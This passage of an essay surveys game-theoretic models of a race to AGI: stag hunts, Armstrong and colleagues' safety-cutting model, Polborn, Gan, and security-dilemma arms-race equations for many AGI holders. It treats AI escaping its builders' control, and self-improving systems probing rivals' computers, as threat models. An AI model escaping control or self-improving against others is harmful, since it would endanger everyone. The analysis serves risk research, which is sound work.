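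A post by the LessWrong user ikaxas, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), puts the boundary in terms of the chance of doom. Winning the race with an obedient superintelligence is worth W, losing to a rival's obedient system costs W, and a system that escapes control costs everyone D. If the chance of escape is p, a player who builds while the other pauses expects (1 − p)W − pD. Pausing together gives 0. Building is tempting only if

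p < W/(W + D)

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt once the chance of doom reaches 10 per cent, or 1 per cent if doom is ninety-nine times as bad. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect this threshold, because a player whose rival has paused can't lose. One reader objected that for an individual leader, winning could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age, which might make winning very valuable. If winning were as good as doom is bad, the threshold would be 50 per cent.

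*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Adding new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes makes matters worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology.

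### When the rival is already moving

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much gloomier conclusion: however terrible the shared catastrophe, it does nothing to deter the racers. In Tan's model two players wait to deploy AGI, and the game ends when one of them does. The system is worth V, deploying it costs I, and it is safe with probability π. If it is not safe, each player loses D. When the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

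Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

Both lines contain the catastrophe, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better than following if V is above I/π, whatever D is. But leading has a positive expected value only if πV also covers the expected catastrophe. Between these two limits lies what Tan calls the suicide region, where a player would rather deploy at an expected loss than let the other do it:

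I/π < V < [I + (1 − π)D]/π

Suppose I is 8, π is 0.8 and D is 100. The region then runs from V = 10 to V = 35. At V = 20, the leader's expected payoff is −12 and the follower's is −20, so each player wants to lead. If D rises to 1,000, the lower limit stays at 10 and the upper limit rises to 260, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which players race towards an expected loss.

The lower limit, which triggers the race, comes from comparing leading only with following. It leaves out the 0 that both players would get if nobody deployed. Tan uses that 0 to work out when leading is profitable and when a planner who counted both players' losses would deploy, but doesn't treat it as an outcome the players could reach by both holding back. If we add that outcome and assume that two players who both rush have an even chance of leading, then at V = 20 rushing together is worth −16 each. That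 is better than following but worse than deploying alone, and all three are worse than 0, which makes the suicide region a stag hunt. The prisoner's dilemma begins where that region ends, at V = 35, when deploying alone becomes profitable. It continues up to V = 60, where two players who both rush break even and Tan's planner would first be willing to deploy. With a hundred players, the break-even point is [I + 100(1 − π)D]/π, or 2,510, so the dilemma covers a far wider range.

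Tan anticipates part of this objection. The countries in the RAND report choose before a race begins, whereas Tan's players are already in one and assume their rival will accelerate. If the rival is sure to deploy, rushing is the best reply. But then the players race because of what they expect of each other. The fact that D cancels out explains only why fear of the catastrophe doesn't stop a player who already expects the rival to deploy.

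Two other beliefs shift the limits. The first is about the share of the value, S, that a follower can get. With this share included, the lower limit becomes I/[(1 − 2S)π] and the upper one [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π]. With S = 0.45 and the same numbers as before, leading has a positive value above about V = 64 but beats following only above V = 100, so the suicide region disappears.

The other is a player's belief in its own carefulness. Suppose a player thinks its own system is 80 per cent likely to be safe and the rival's only 75 per cent. The risk of catastrophe no longer cancels out, because the player believes that going first lowers everyone's risk by five percentage points. With D at 100, this is worth 5 to the player, and the lower limit falls from 10 to 3.75. The more such a player fears a catastrophe, the sooner it deploys. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads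 of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, though their companies cannot all be the most careful.

### Is racing in the racer's own interest?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that even a selfish state should not race. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then change these payoffs in three steps.

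1. Racing makes several catastrophes more likely, and the winner would suffer from them too. AI could escape control, its owners could misuse it, a frightened rival could start a preventive war, disruptions could pile up until society broke down, or people could hand over power bit by bit. Solving alignment would by itself prevent only the escape. They lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1.
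2. A lead may not bring domination. An AGI might overwhelm rivals with today's systems but not those only slightly behind, and rivals could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. Racing alone falls from 4 to 3.
3. Cooperation has benefits of its own, such as joint safety research and less danger of war. The payoff when neither races rises from 3 to 5.

After the first step the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but a worse one. After the second, racing alone is no better than mutual restraint, but racing still never does worse than holding back. Only the third step produces a stag hunt. In their tables, then, the value of cooperation changes the game more than the danger of a race does. They do not lower the lone racer's payoff for the risks in the first step, though it would run many of them too. Doing so could have produced a stag hunt sooner.

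Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of their numbers should matter much. If the final payoffs are taken literally, holding back is worthwhile when the probability that the rival races is below two thirds. With ninety-nine rivals, if any one of them racing did as much damage as a single rival would, each rival's probability of racing would have to be below about 1.1 per cent.

They do not say whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race, because they think no rival is certain to. They also expect that a state which races makes its rivals more likely to follow, so a holder cannot treat the others' probability of racing as fixed. Even in their original prisoner's dilemma, a state whose rival always copied its choice would get 3 for holding back and 2 for racing. One of two superpowers might have such influence over its rival, but one of a hundred holders,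 most of them far from the frontier, would probably have little. It would have none over a rival that had to decide without seeing what it did.

In 2025 they denied that a race to AGI was under way. They pointed to modest government investment, staff who moved freely between laboratories, and the many developers who published their best models. The mood had changed by September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Conitzer quotes his statement that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". One employee's view is weak evidence about governments, but companies that believe this of each other are closer to Tan's starting point than to the RAND report's.

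Even people who are racing may be making a mistake. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly". Katzke and Futerman point out that the case for racing rests on the belief that superintelligence would overpower any army, and that such a system could also overpower the state that built it if that state lost control. Yet they also show how a cautious state can decide to build one. If the state sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system and a 20 per cent chance that a rival will build one if it holds back, and it considers subjection as bad as loss of control, it will build. With ninety-nine independent rivals, a chance of little more than 0.1 per cent for each would be enough to lead it to the same decision.

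### Which beliefs lead to which game

Most of the disagreement is about what a holder thinks it would add by starting self-improvement, both if everyone else held back and if others had already begun.

| What holders believe | The game they are in |
|---|---|
| The harm is small, or everyone shares in the benefits, so that all starting is better than none starting | A race that everyone welcomes |
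| Starting alone pays, but all starting leaves everyone worse off | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Starting alone does not pay, but it does once others have started, because the harm is then mostly unavoidable or being second is so bad | Stag hunt |
| Starting never pays, because each new process adds more harm than its owner gains | No race, if the holders understand the risk |

Real holders would disagree about r. Suppose ninety-nine of them put it at 1.5 and one optimist puts it at 0.5. The optimist starts, because starting is dominant for that holder. If each process adds its own risk, the other ninety-nine still do best to hold back, and only one process runs. If one process is as risky as a hundred, each of the ninety-nine now expects −1.5 from holding back and −0.5 from starting, so they all start too.

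## Does adding actors make each one go faster?

In the games so far, a holder chooses only whether to start self-improvement or hold back. Holders who have started must also choose how fast to go and how careful to be. Herd wants fewer holders partly because each one is another possible attacker. Economists who model AI races have asked whether adding a competitor makes the existing ones hurry. Their answers conflict, mainly because they make different assumptions about whose carelessness causes the catastrophe.

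### Cutting safety to finish first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model that later work on AI races keeps returning to. In it, n teams compete to build the first AI. Chance gives each team a capability c between 0 and µ (mu), with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is

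c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference, because the losers never finish.

µ determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score. If µ is 10, that point rarely makes up for a lack of skill. If µ is 0.5, any team without precautions beats any team that is completely safe.

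A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, two things change:

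- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, however many teams there are. Winning is worth s and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so each bit of extra chance is worth es. The gain is εes/µ.
- Its AI is more dangerous by ε, which only matters if it wins. The loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

es/µ = 1/n

s = µ/(en)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With more teams, each team gains just as much from taking less care, but its own carelessness is less likely to matter. With a hundred teams, another team's AI determines the outcome 99% of the time.

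### What the teams know about one another

If each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's, it can adjust its safety to its strength. In equilibrium it chooses

s = x/(en − e + 1)

up to the maximum of 1. With e = 0.5, a team of a given capability divides it by 1.5 if there are two teams, by 3 if there are five and by 50.5 if there are a hundred. A very able team can afford to be safe, and a weak one gambles.

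When all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the two strongest teams matters. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team could win by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning this way would be worth about s − Δ to the second team, while losing is worth (1 − e)s, so it gives up if s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore sets s at Δ/e. This lets it be completely safe when it is far ahead, but leaves it with very little safety when a rival is close behind.

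The table shows the risk of disaster for e = 0.5 and µ = 2.

| What teams know | 2 teams | 5 teams | 100 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% | 96% |
| Only their own | 19% | 44% | 96% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% | 96% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Whether it is higher when each team knows only its own capability or when all capabilities are public depends on the parameters. With e = 0.2 and µ = 0.5, for example, five teams run a 77 per cent risk in the first case and 60 per cent in the second. In the thought experiment of a hundred AGIs, the systems know one another's strength almost exactly, which was supposed to keep the peace. But the leader would also know how close its nearest rival was. Among a hundred teams with µ = 2, the average capability gap between the top two is only about 0.02.

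More teams can also make the race safer if capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With e = 0.5 and µ = 10, a team in a two-team race takes risks only if its capability is below 1.5. The stronger team always wins, so the winner takes risks only if both teams are below 1.5, which happens about 2 per cent of the time. With five teams, the threshold rises to 3, but all five are below it only about 0.2 per cent of the time, so the risk of disaster falls from 0.75 per cent to 0.04 per cent. However, the threshold keeps rising as teams join. With a hundred teams it is 50.5, far above any team's capability, so the winner always takes risks and the risk of disaster is 80 per cent.

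In the case without information, enmity and the number of teams affect risk only through their product, en, so halving the enmity cancels the effect of doubling the number of teams. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) show in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that an agreement to share the prize works like a fall in enmity. If the winner gives away half the prize to causes that every firm values as much as its own profits, enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.25. In the example with µ = 2, the risk among five teams then drops from 20 per cent to zero. Among a hundred teams, it drops only from 96 to 92 per cent, and it would reach zero only if enmity fell to 0.02.

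### When the pool of resources is fixed

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a new team brings its own capability into the race. But if chips and researchers are limited, a new competitor has to take some from the others. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while putting more into safety makes doom less likely but delays AGI's arrival.

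They find that if the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm devotes a larger part of its share to speed. The industry as a whole therefore moves faster and spends less on safety. AGI arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in doom.

There is also a critical number of firms above which achieving AGI changes from an expected gain for a firm to an expected loss, and the firms race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that they do so because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, which is much like Tan's reason. She and her co-authors think this helps explain why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster while building as fast as they can. But whether Tan's players rush at an expected loss depends on the value of the prize, while in Dziuda and her co-authors' model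 firms can end up doing so just because more of them have joined.

Armstrong and colleagues' formula can illustrate such a cutoff, although Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues derive theirs from a different model. Suppose that, compared with nobody building AI, success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth −4 to everyone. If the risk of disaster is p, winning is worth (1 − p) − 4p, which is zero at a risk of 20 per cent. In the no-information case with e = 0.5 and µ = 2, five teams run that risk. Six teams run a risk of 33 per cent, so the winner expects −0.67. A loser expects −2.33, because e = 0.5 puts a rival's success halfway between winning and disaster, at −1.5. All six teams would be better off if nobody built AI, but each still prefers winning to losing.

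Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that their effect on the risk of doom reverses once the number of developers passes the cutoff. Dziuda says that when there are few developers, more resources may improve safety, because developers then have enough for both safety and speed. In a crowded market, extra chips increase the risk. Dividing the world's chips equally among a hundred holders to prevent anyone from dominating would create a very crowded market in which each developer had very few resources.

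### Why a crowd might be more careful

A year earlier, one of the three economists had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) finds that two competitors are the worst case and that each additional one makes the race less reckless.

His example is the atomic bomb. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and nobody could be certain how large an explosion that would take. In the model, N players likewise develop a technology with an unknown danger threshold. Each chooses how loosely to restrict its own version, and if the loosest one crosses the threshold, everyone dies. If it doesn't, the players compete for a prize. A player with looseness x wins with probability

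x^α / (sum of x^α over all players)

where a larger α means that a small advantage counts for more. A catastrophe costs every player 1, and winning is worth π.

In Polborn's model, a player who is more careful than the least careful one gives up some chance of winning and makes nobody safer, so in any pure-strategy equilibrium, where nobody chooses at random, all players are equally careful. If one of them then became slightly less careful, its chance of winning would rise in proportion to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. That is a quarter for two players and about a hundredth for a hundred. The added risk doesn't shrink in the same way, because the player's technology can kill everyone even if it loses the contest, and death is equally bad for the player however many others die too ("dead is dead", as Polborn puts it). In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a team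 that loses can do no harm, so a team with many rivals hardly needs to worry about its own carelessness.

When risk rises in proportion to looseness, with π = 0.1 and α = 30, Polborn's formula for the least risky equilibrium gives a 42 per cent chance of catastrophe for two players and 2.9 per cent for a hundred.

But the formula tests only whether a player would gain from loosening its restrictions slightly, and in a crowd a larger loosening can bring a much larger benefit. If one player among the hundred loosens its restrictions by 22 per cent, its chance of winning rises from 1 to about 80 per cent, while the chance of catastrophe rises only from 2.9 to 3.5 per cent, so no player would hold back. Polborn also states a stricter condition, under which no player gains from either a small or a large loosening. In this example, that condition gives a chance of catastrophe of about 25 per cent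 for a hundred players and still 42 per cent for two. A hundred players are still safer than two, but by much less than the formula suggests.

Polborn's comparison also assumes that newcomers are no keener to win than existing players. The keenest player alone determines which levels of looseness can last, because the others have to match that player. The physicist Arthur Compton once wrote that slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of mankind. A player with his view would have π = 0. At the other extreme, a player with π = 1 would accept a coin toss between the prize and the end of the world. If one of the hundred players has π = 1, the same condition gives a 67 per cent chance of catastrophe in the example. A hundred holders are more likely than two to include such a player.

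There is also always a worse equilibrium, in which everyone drops all restraint. Once the others have dropped theirs, one player's caution no longer reduces the risk, much as in Conitzer's house full of candles. Polborn notes that players could avoid this equilibrium if they moved one after another.

### What is one more month worth?

Unlike the previous two models, the one in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) starts from a particular forecast of AI development. It covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

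Hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has happened yet. Gan adds it up over the takeoff period. A cumulative hazard of H gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H), so 1.39 corresponds to 75 per cent. Some of the danger comes from using a capable system, and the rest from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows.

Going slower leaves more time for safety research before the most dangerous systems arrive. In Gan's baseline, a year of that research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. But people also live longer with each risky system along the way. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. If V is 1 per cent, an extra month lowers cumulative hazard by 0.01. Without any safety learning, V would be negative in his baseline and there would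 be no point in slowing down.

Each laboratory has a stake B that it keeps if there is no catastrophe, and it may also win a prize Π (capital pi) for commercial leadership. Its payoff is

e^(−H_ind) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

Here H_ind is the industry's total cumulative hazard, T is the number of months until the laboratory finishes, r is its monthly discount rate, and p is its chance of winning the prize. Finishing earlier raises p, because each month of head start multiplies the laboratory's odds against a given rival by e^κ, where κ (kappa) measures how much speed matters.

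Now let one of N equal laboratories finish a month earlier by doing more research.

1. Its own development becomes more dangerous by V. Gan first assumes that each laboratory accounts for one Nth of the industry's hazard, so the total rises by only V/N.
2. The laboratory gains r, because it gets its payoff a month sooner.
3. It also gains a better chance at the prize. Its probability of winning starts at 1/N and rises by κ(N − 1)/N². Measured against everything the laboratory stands to receive, this is worth κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is now the prize's share of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + NB).

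The laboratory stops speeding up when the added hazard equals the two gains:

V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The right-hand side is the hurdle, the reduction in hazard that one more month must bring before a racing laboratory will accept the delay.

The hurdle is much lower under a common rule that sets one research share for all laboratories. They all speed up together, so the whole of V counts and no laboratory wins a prize for getting ahead. The laboratories are jointly best off where V = r. The gap between the two hurdles has two parts. The first, (N − 1)r, is the hazard externality, which exists because each laboratory counts only a fraction of the hazard its speed adds. The second, κ(N − 1)π, comes from the contest, in which every laboratory tries to take the same prize from the others.

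### Two, three and four laboratories

For three laboratories, Gan sets r at 0.25 per cent a month, π at one half and κ at 0.075, which means a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds by about 2.5. Discounting adds 0.25 percentage points to the hurdle, the hazard externality adds 0.5 and the contest adds 7.5, for a total of about 8.3 per cent. That is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The table shows the consequences.

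| Situation | Share of computing power spent on research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three laboratories, prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four laboratories racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The hurdle rises from 5.0 per cent with two laboratories to 10.6 per cent with four. The research share rises far more steeply than the hurdle, because V increases only slowly with research and reaching even a modestly higher hurdle takes much more of it. With four laboratories, each already spends everything on research except the 5 per cent reserved for safety, so adding a fifth laboratory could not make them go any faster.

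The 18 months and the 75 per cent are scenario figures, which Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that three racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research, and chooses κ to make the model match that assumption. The model therefore takes the speed of three laboratories as given, without explaining it, and predicts what two or four would do.

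Other inputs change the answer considerably. If a full-speed takeoff carries a 25 per cent risk instead of 75 per cent, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, and the hurdle for racing laboratories is about 7 times the common one instead of 33 times. With a risk below about 12 per cent, no value of κ makes three laboratories settle on 50 per cent research, because discounting and the hazard externality already push them past that share. κ also cannot be fitted this way if the takeoff takes less than about 13 months. The common rule in the table is also extreme, since 0.06 per cent is close to a halt. The best rule that delays the end of the takeoff by at most a year leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

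Gan also tries to work out how much of the danger is due to the contest and how much to laboratories ignoring part of the hazard they add. Together, these causes raise the risk from 6 per cent under the common rule to 75 per cent. If a lottery decides who gets the prize, the risk falls to 12 per cent, so removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap. If laboratories still compete but each counts all the hazard it adds, the risk falls to 33 per cent, which leaves the contest responsible for only 39 per cent of the gap. The two causes amplify each other, because a laboratory that counts only a third of its hazard will take three times the risk for the same gain, including a better chance at the prize.

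The laboratories offset part of the benefit of better safety research by going faster. If the same effort produced safety knowledge 25 per cent faster, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent at unchanged speed. But the laboratories would raise their research share from 50 to 61 per cent in response, so the risk would fall only to 66 per cent. Safety audits, such as those in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that six companies signed in September 2026, do not remove the incentive to hurry.

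### One laboratory slows down, or all of them publish

In Gan's baseline, if one of the three laboratories slows to the common rule's 0.06 per cent by itself, the other two cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. This reduction is 27 per cent of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. They expect that if one firm convincingly commits to slowing down, its competitors will slow down too, sometimes by enough to leave every firm better off.

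In Gan's model, if one of N laboratories holds back slightly, its rivals also slow down when the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the stake that each laboratory keeps anyway. With three laboratories the threshold is 3 times the stake, which is exactly Gan's baseline value. With a hundred it would be 9,800 times, and rivals would speed up slightly if the prize were any smaller.

Publishing could slow laboratories much more. If every laboratory immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and both the contest and the hazard externality would disappear. A laboratory's discovery would move the whole industry forward, with all of the danger that brings, and the laboratory itself would gain only an earlier finish. Gan finds that laboratories would then slow to the pace of the common rule.

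Burtsev's open network, in which shared findings make everyone faster, seems to contradict this. Burtsev takes the members' effort as given, while Gan derives it from their incentives. But Gan's model leaves out the gain from pooling research. It measures the industry's research by the average contribution, so three laboratories that share their findings get no further than one working alone at the same rate. Sharing would probably weaken the motive to hurry but also make each hour of work more productive, and neither model shows which effect would be larger. Gan adds that, in practice, published findings come out late, omit private research and also reach foreign rivals.

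### From four laboratories to a hundred

Gan's results cover up to five laboratories, so applying his formulas to a hundred is an extrapolation. It shows how much the results depend on the assumption that each of N laboratories contributes 1/N of the hazard. He makes that assumption to isolate the effect of competition, and warns that it does not estimate how much danger another laboratory would actually add. He also gives a version in which each laboratory's hazard stays the same regardless of the number of laboratories. The table uses his baseline values for the prize, the stake, κ and r.

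| Laboratories | Monthly hurdle if total hazard is fixed | Monthly hurdle if each adds its own hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| 100 | 46.6% | 1.4% |

A laboratory gains less from hurrying when there are a hundred laboratories than when there are three. This holds in both columns, although one suggests that a hundred laboratories would move very fast and the other that they would move very slowly. A laboratory that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize. With ninety-nine level rivals, the same lead raises its chance only from 1 to 2.4 per cent. When discounting is included, finishing a month earlier raises a laboratory's payoff by about 2.75 per cent among three laboratories and 0.47 per cent among a hundred.

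The columns differ in how much of the hazard it creates each laboratory takes into account. If total hazard is fixed, each of a hundred laboratories counts only a hundredth of the hazard added when they all speed up together, so the high hurdle is 0.47 multiplied by 100. If each laboratory adds its own hazard, it still counts a third, as it did when there were three laboratories, so the low hurdle is 0.47 multiplied by 3. A laboratory in the second case is careful because it has a stake to protect and almost no chance of winning the prize.

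A hundred careful laboratories would still be in more danger. Judging by the cases Gan solved, each would spend between 0.33 and 3.1 per cent of its computing power on research at a hurdle of 1.4 per cent. Even at 0.33 per cent, their combined hazards give a chance of catastrophe above 98 per cent. If total hazard is instead fixed, all hundred race at the 95 per cent limit and the risk is 81 per cent, the same as with four laboratories. Gan likewise finds that total risk rises from one laboratory to five when each adds its own hazard, even though the hurdle starts to fall after three.

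If total hazard is fixed, discounting matters more as the number of laboratories grows. In this example, the contest's part of the hurdle can never exceed 22.5 per cent a month, however many laboratories join, while the discounting part, Nr, grows without limit and becomes the larger of the two at about 86 laboratories. If r doubled to 0.5 per cent, the common rule's hurdle would rise by a quarter of a percentage point, and the hurdle for a hundred laboratories would rise by 25 points. The economists Growiec and Prettner, whose work Tan discusses, found that a higher risk of extinction makes people discount the future more heavily, so a higher risk could make a large group hurry even more.

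The right assumption about hazard depends on the kind of danger. If each AGI could go wrong independently, the hazards add up. If all of them share one flaw, the risk works as in Conitzer's flammable house and Polborn's model. Neither case is much like the assumption that total hazard is fixed, under which a new laboratory makes the existing ones less dangerous just by joining them.

Gan also gives every laboratory the same computing power, so a hundred laboratories would need about 33 times as many chips as three. If most of a hundred holders only run systems that others have built, few compete for the prize. In Gan's baseline, half of the hazard at full speed comes from the use of capable AI. Some eighty holders running copies could add to that half, and so make the world more dangerous, without training anything or making the leaders go faster.

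## How can purely defensive preparation cause an arms race?

In most of the models so far, holders hurry because they hope to win something. But even if every holder only wants to keep what it has, each may order its AGI to improve itself in case another wants more. The others then face a more powerful system and have the same reason to improve their own.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named this problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that groups living side by side with no authority above them have to fear attack, so they acquire power to escape the power of others. This makes the others less secure and "compels them to prepare for the worst". Since no group can ever feel entirely safe, they all keep acquiring more power.

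A security dilemma arises when steps one actor takes to be safer make others less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts this with safety at home, where bars on the windows alarm only burglars. Countries have fewer ways to protect themselves without threatening others. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any rival's trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British saw it as a threat and often overlooked how vulnerable German trade and colonies already were to the British navy.

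A holder's good intentions offer its rivals limited reassurance, partly because no government can bind its successors, and an obedient AGI would serve an aggressive successor just as well. People who know they mean no harm also tend to assume that everyone else knows it. Jervis quotes a 1949 Senate hearing at which Dean Acheson, the US Secretary of State, agreed that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the NATO treaty. Anyone who reasons like this will take a rival's defensive response as proof that the rival is planning aggression.

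The dilemma is worst for actors who could not survive a mistake. During the debate about the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could survive letting the Soviet Union get ahead for a while. Supporters thought that if the Soviets got the bomb first, catastrophe was "all but certain". AGI holders would have the same argument about self-improvement, and which side they took would depend on how fast they expected a lead to grow.

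### Four worlds

Jervis sorts situations by whether attack or defence has the advantage, and by whether an observer can tell defensive arms from offensive ones.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive arms look like offensive ones** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states have to act like aggressors | A dilemma remains, but all can be fairly secure at once |
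| **Defensive arms look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; offensive arms give warning of it | Doubly stable |

Jervis thinks most periods of history come closest to the top right, because attackers usually have to overcome fortifications, but the armies behind them can also march out to attack. Europe before 1914 resembled the top left only because its leaders misjudged the technology. They expected whoever attacked first to win quickly, but trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. He argues that if they had understood this, they would have been in the safest of the four worlds.

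Self-improvement makes an AGI better at finding and repairing flaws in its holder's computers, and equally better at finding flaws in other people's. A rival who learns that the system has improved therefore can't tell whether the purpose is defense or attack. Even the size of the improvement may be unclear. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often measure the wrong thing, so rivals can easily disagree about who is ahead. Some uses of an AGI, such as vaccine design, look more peaceful than others, but a holder could move the same chips to weapons design in an afternoon.

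Herd would put self-improvement on the left, since he expects attack to be easier than defence. If he is wrong, it belongs on the right, where the dilemma is milder but still exists.

Research on what rivals could do makes peaceful intentions even harder to show. Jervis's example is the missile submarine, which can destroy cities in retaliation but is little use for destroying other submarines. Two countries that relied on such submarines could prove they were peaceful by giving up all research on how to hunt them. But a country that gave up this research would no longer know whether its own submarines were safe. Each country therefore has a defensive reason to study submarine hunting, and becomes better at it by doing so. Herd's holder who investigates whether anyone could make the Sun explode is in the same position. In a more ordinary case from software, the model that Epoch AI's researchers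 tested on Firefox built its attacks from published repairs, because a repair shows where the flaw was.

Purely defensive systems can also threaten rivals. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side can protect its cities, so a country that found a way to protect its own could attack without fear of retaliation. Rendall and colleagues report worries that AI could make a leak-proof missile defence possible, or find the submarines and mobile launchers on which retaliation depends. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to do this, but rivals may not want to rely on that.

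### Richardson's equations for a hundred holders

Jervis also explains how a strong defence can stop a race. If a dollar of offence can be offset with less than a dollar of defence, each reaction is smaller than the move that provoked it. For example, if each of two holders adds half of what the other just added, the first adds 1 unit of arms, its rival adds 0.5, the first adds 0.25, and the additions shrink towards zero, for a total of 2 units. With three holders who react in the same way, the race never dies out. When the first adds 1 unit, the other two add 0.5 each, and every later round also adds 1 unit in total.

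Lewis Fry Richardson, a meteorologist and Quaker who drove an ambulance in the First World War, had turned this kind of reasoning into equations. For n equal holders, they become

dx_i/dt = k × (total arms of the other holders) − a·x_i + g

Here x_i is the quantity of arms that holder i has, k is how strongly it reacts to each unit a rival has, and a is how strongly the cost of its own arms holds it back. The constant g covers every reason for arming that doesn't depend on the others' arms, such as the old grievances Richardson had in mind. If x_i is instead the capability of holder i's AGI, g also includes the wish to cure diseases, so it would be positive even if the holders were friendly with each other.

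When all holders have the same quantity x, the equation simplifies to

dx/dt = [(n − 1)k − a]x + g

If (n − 1)k is less than a, arms settle at g/[a − (n − 1)k]. Otherwise they grow without limit. With a = 1, two holders are stable if k is below 1, but a hundred are stable only if k is below 1/99, or about 0.01. The table shows the results for k = 0.02 and g = 1.

| Holders | Total reaction, (n − 1)k | Level at which arms settle |
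|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 1.22 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 50 |
| 100 | 1.98 | None: arms eventually double every 0.7 time units |

Each holder in a group of a hundred reacts to any one rival as mildly as each holder in a group of two, but it has ninety-nine rivals to react to instead of one. Equal quantities of arms don't prevent a race either. In these equations, holders that start with different quantities move towards equal ones even when all their stocks are growing rapidly.

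Simple arithmetic also shows that security gets harder to achieve as the number of holders grows. Suppose each of n equal holders wants to be able to withstand all the others together, and one unit of defence stops D units of attack. They can all have this security at once only if D is at least n − 1. For two holders, D = 1 is enough, but for a hundred, defence would have to be ninety-nine times as effective as attack. If each fears at most four attackers at a time, D = 4 is enough. Jervis makes a similar point about countries. It is almost impossible for every country to be able to hold off several neighbours alone, so they can hardly all feel secure unless each expects to have allies and few enemies. Winston Churchill, then in charge of the British navy, worried that even warships bought by small countries could be deadly to Britain, because a great power might get hold of them.

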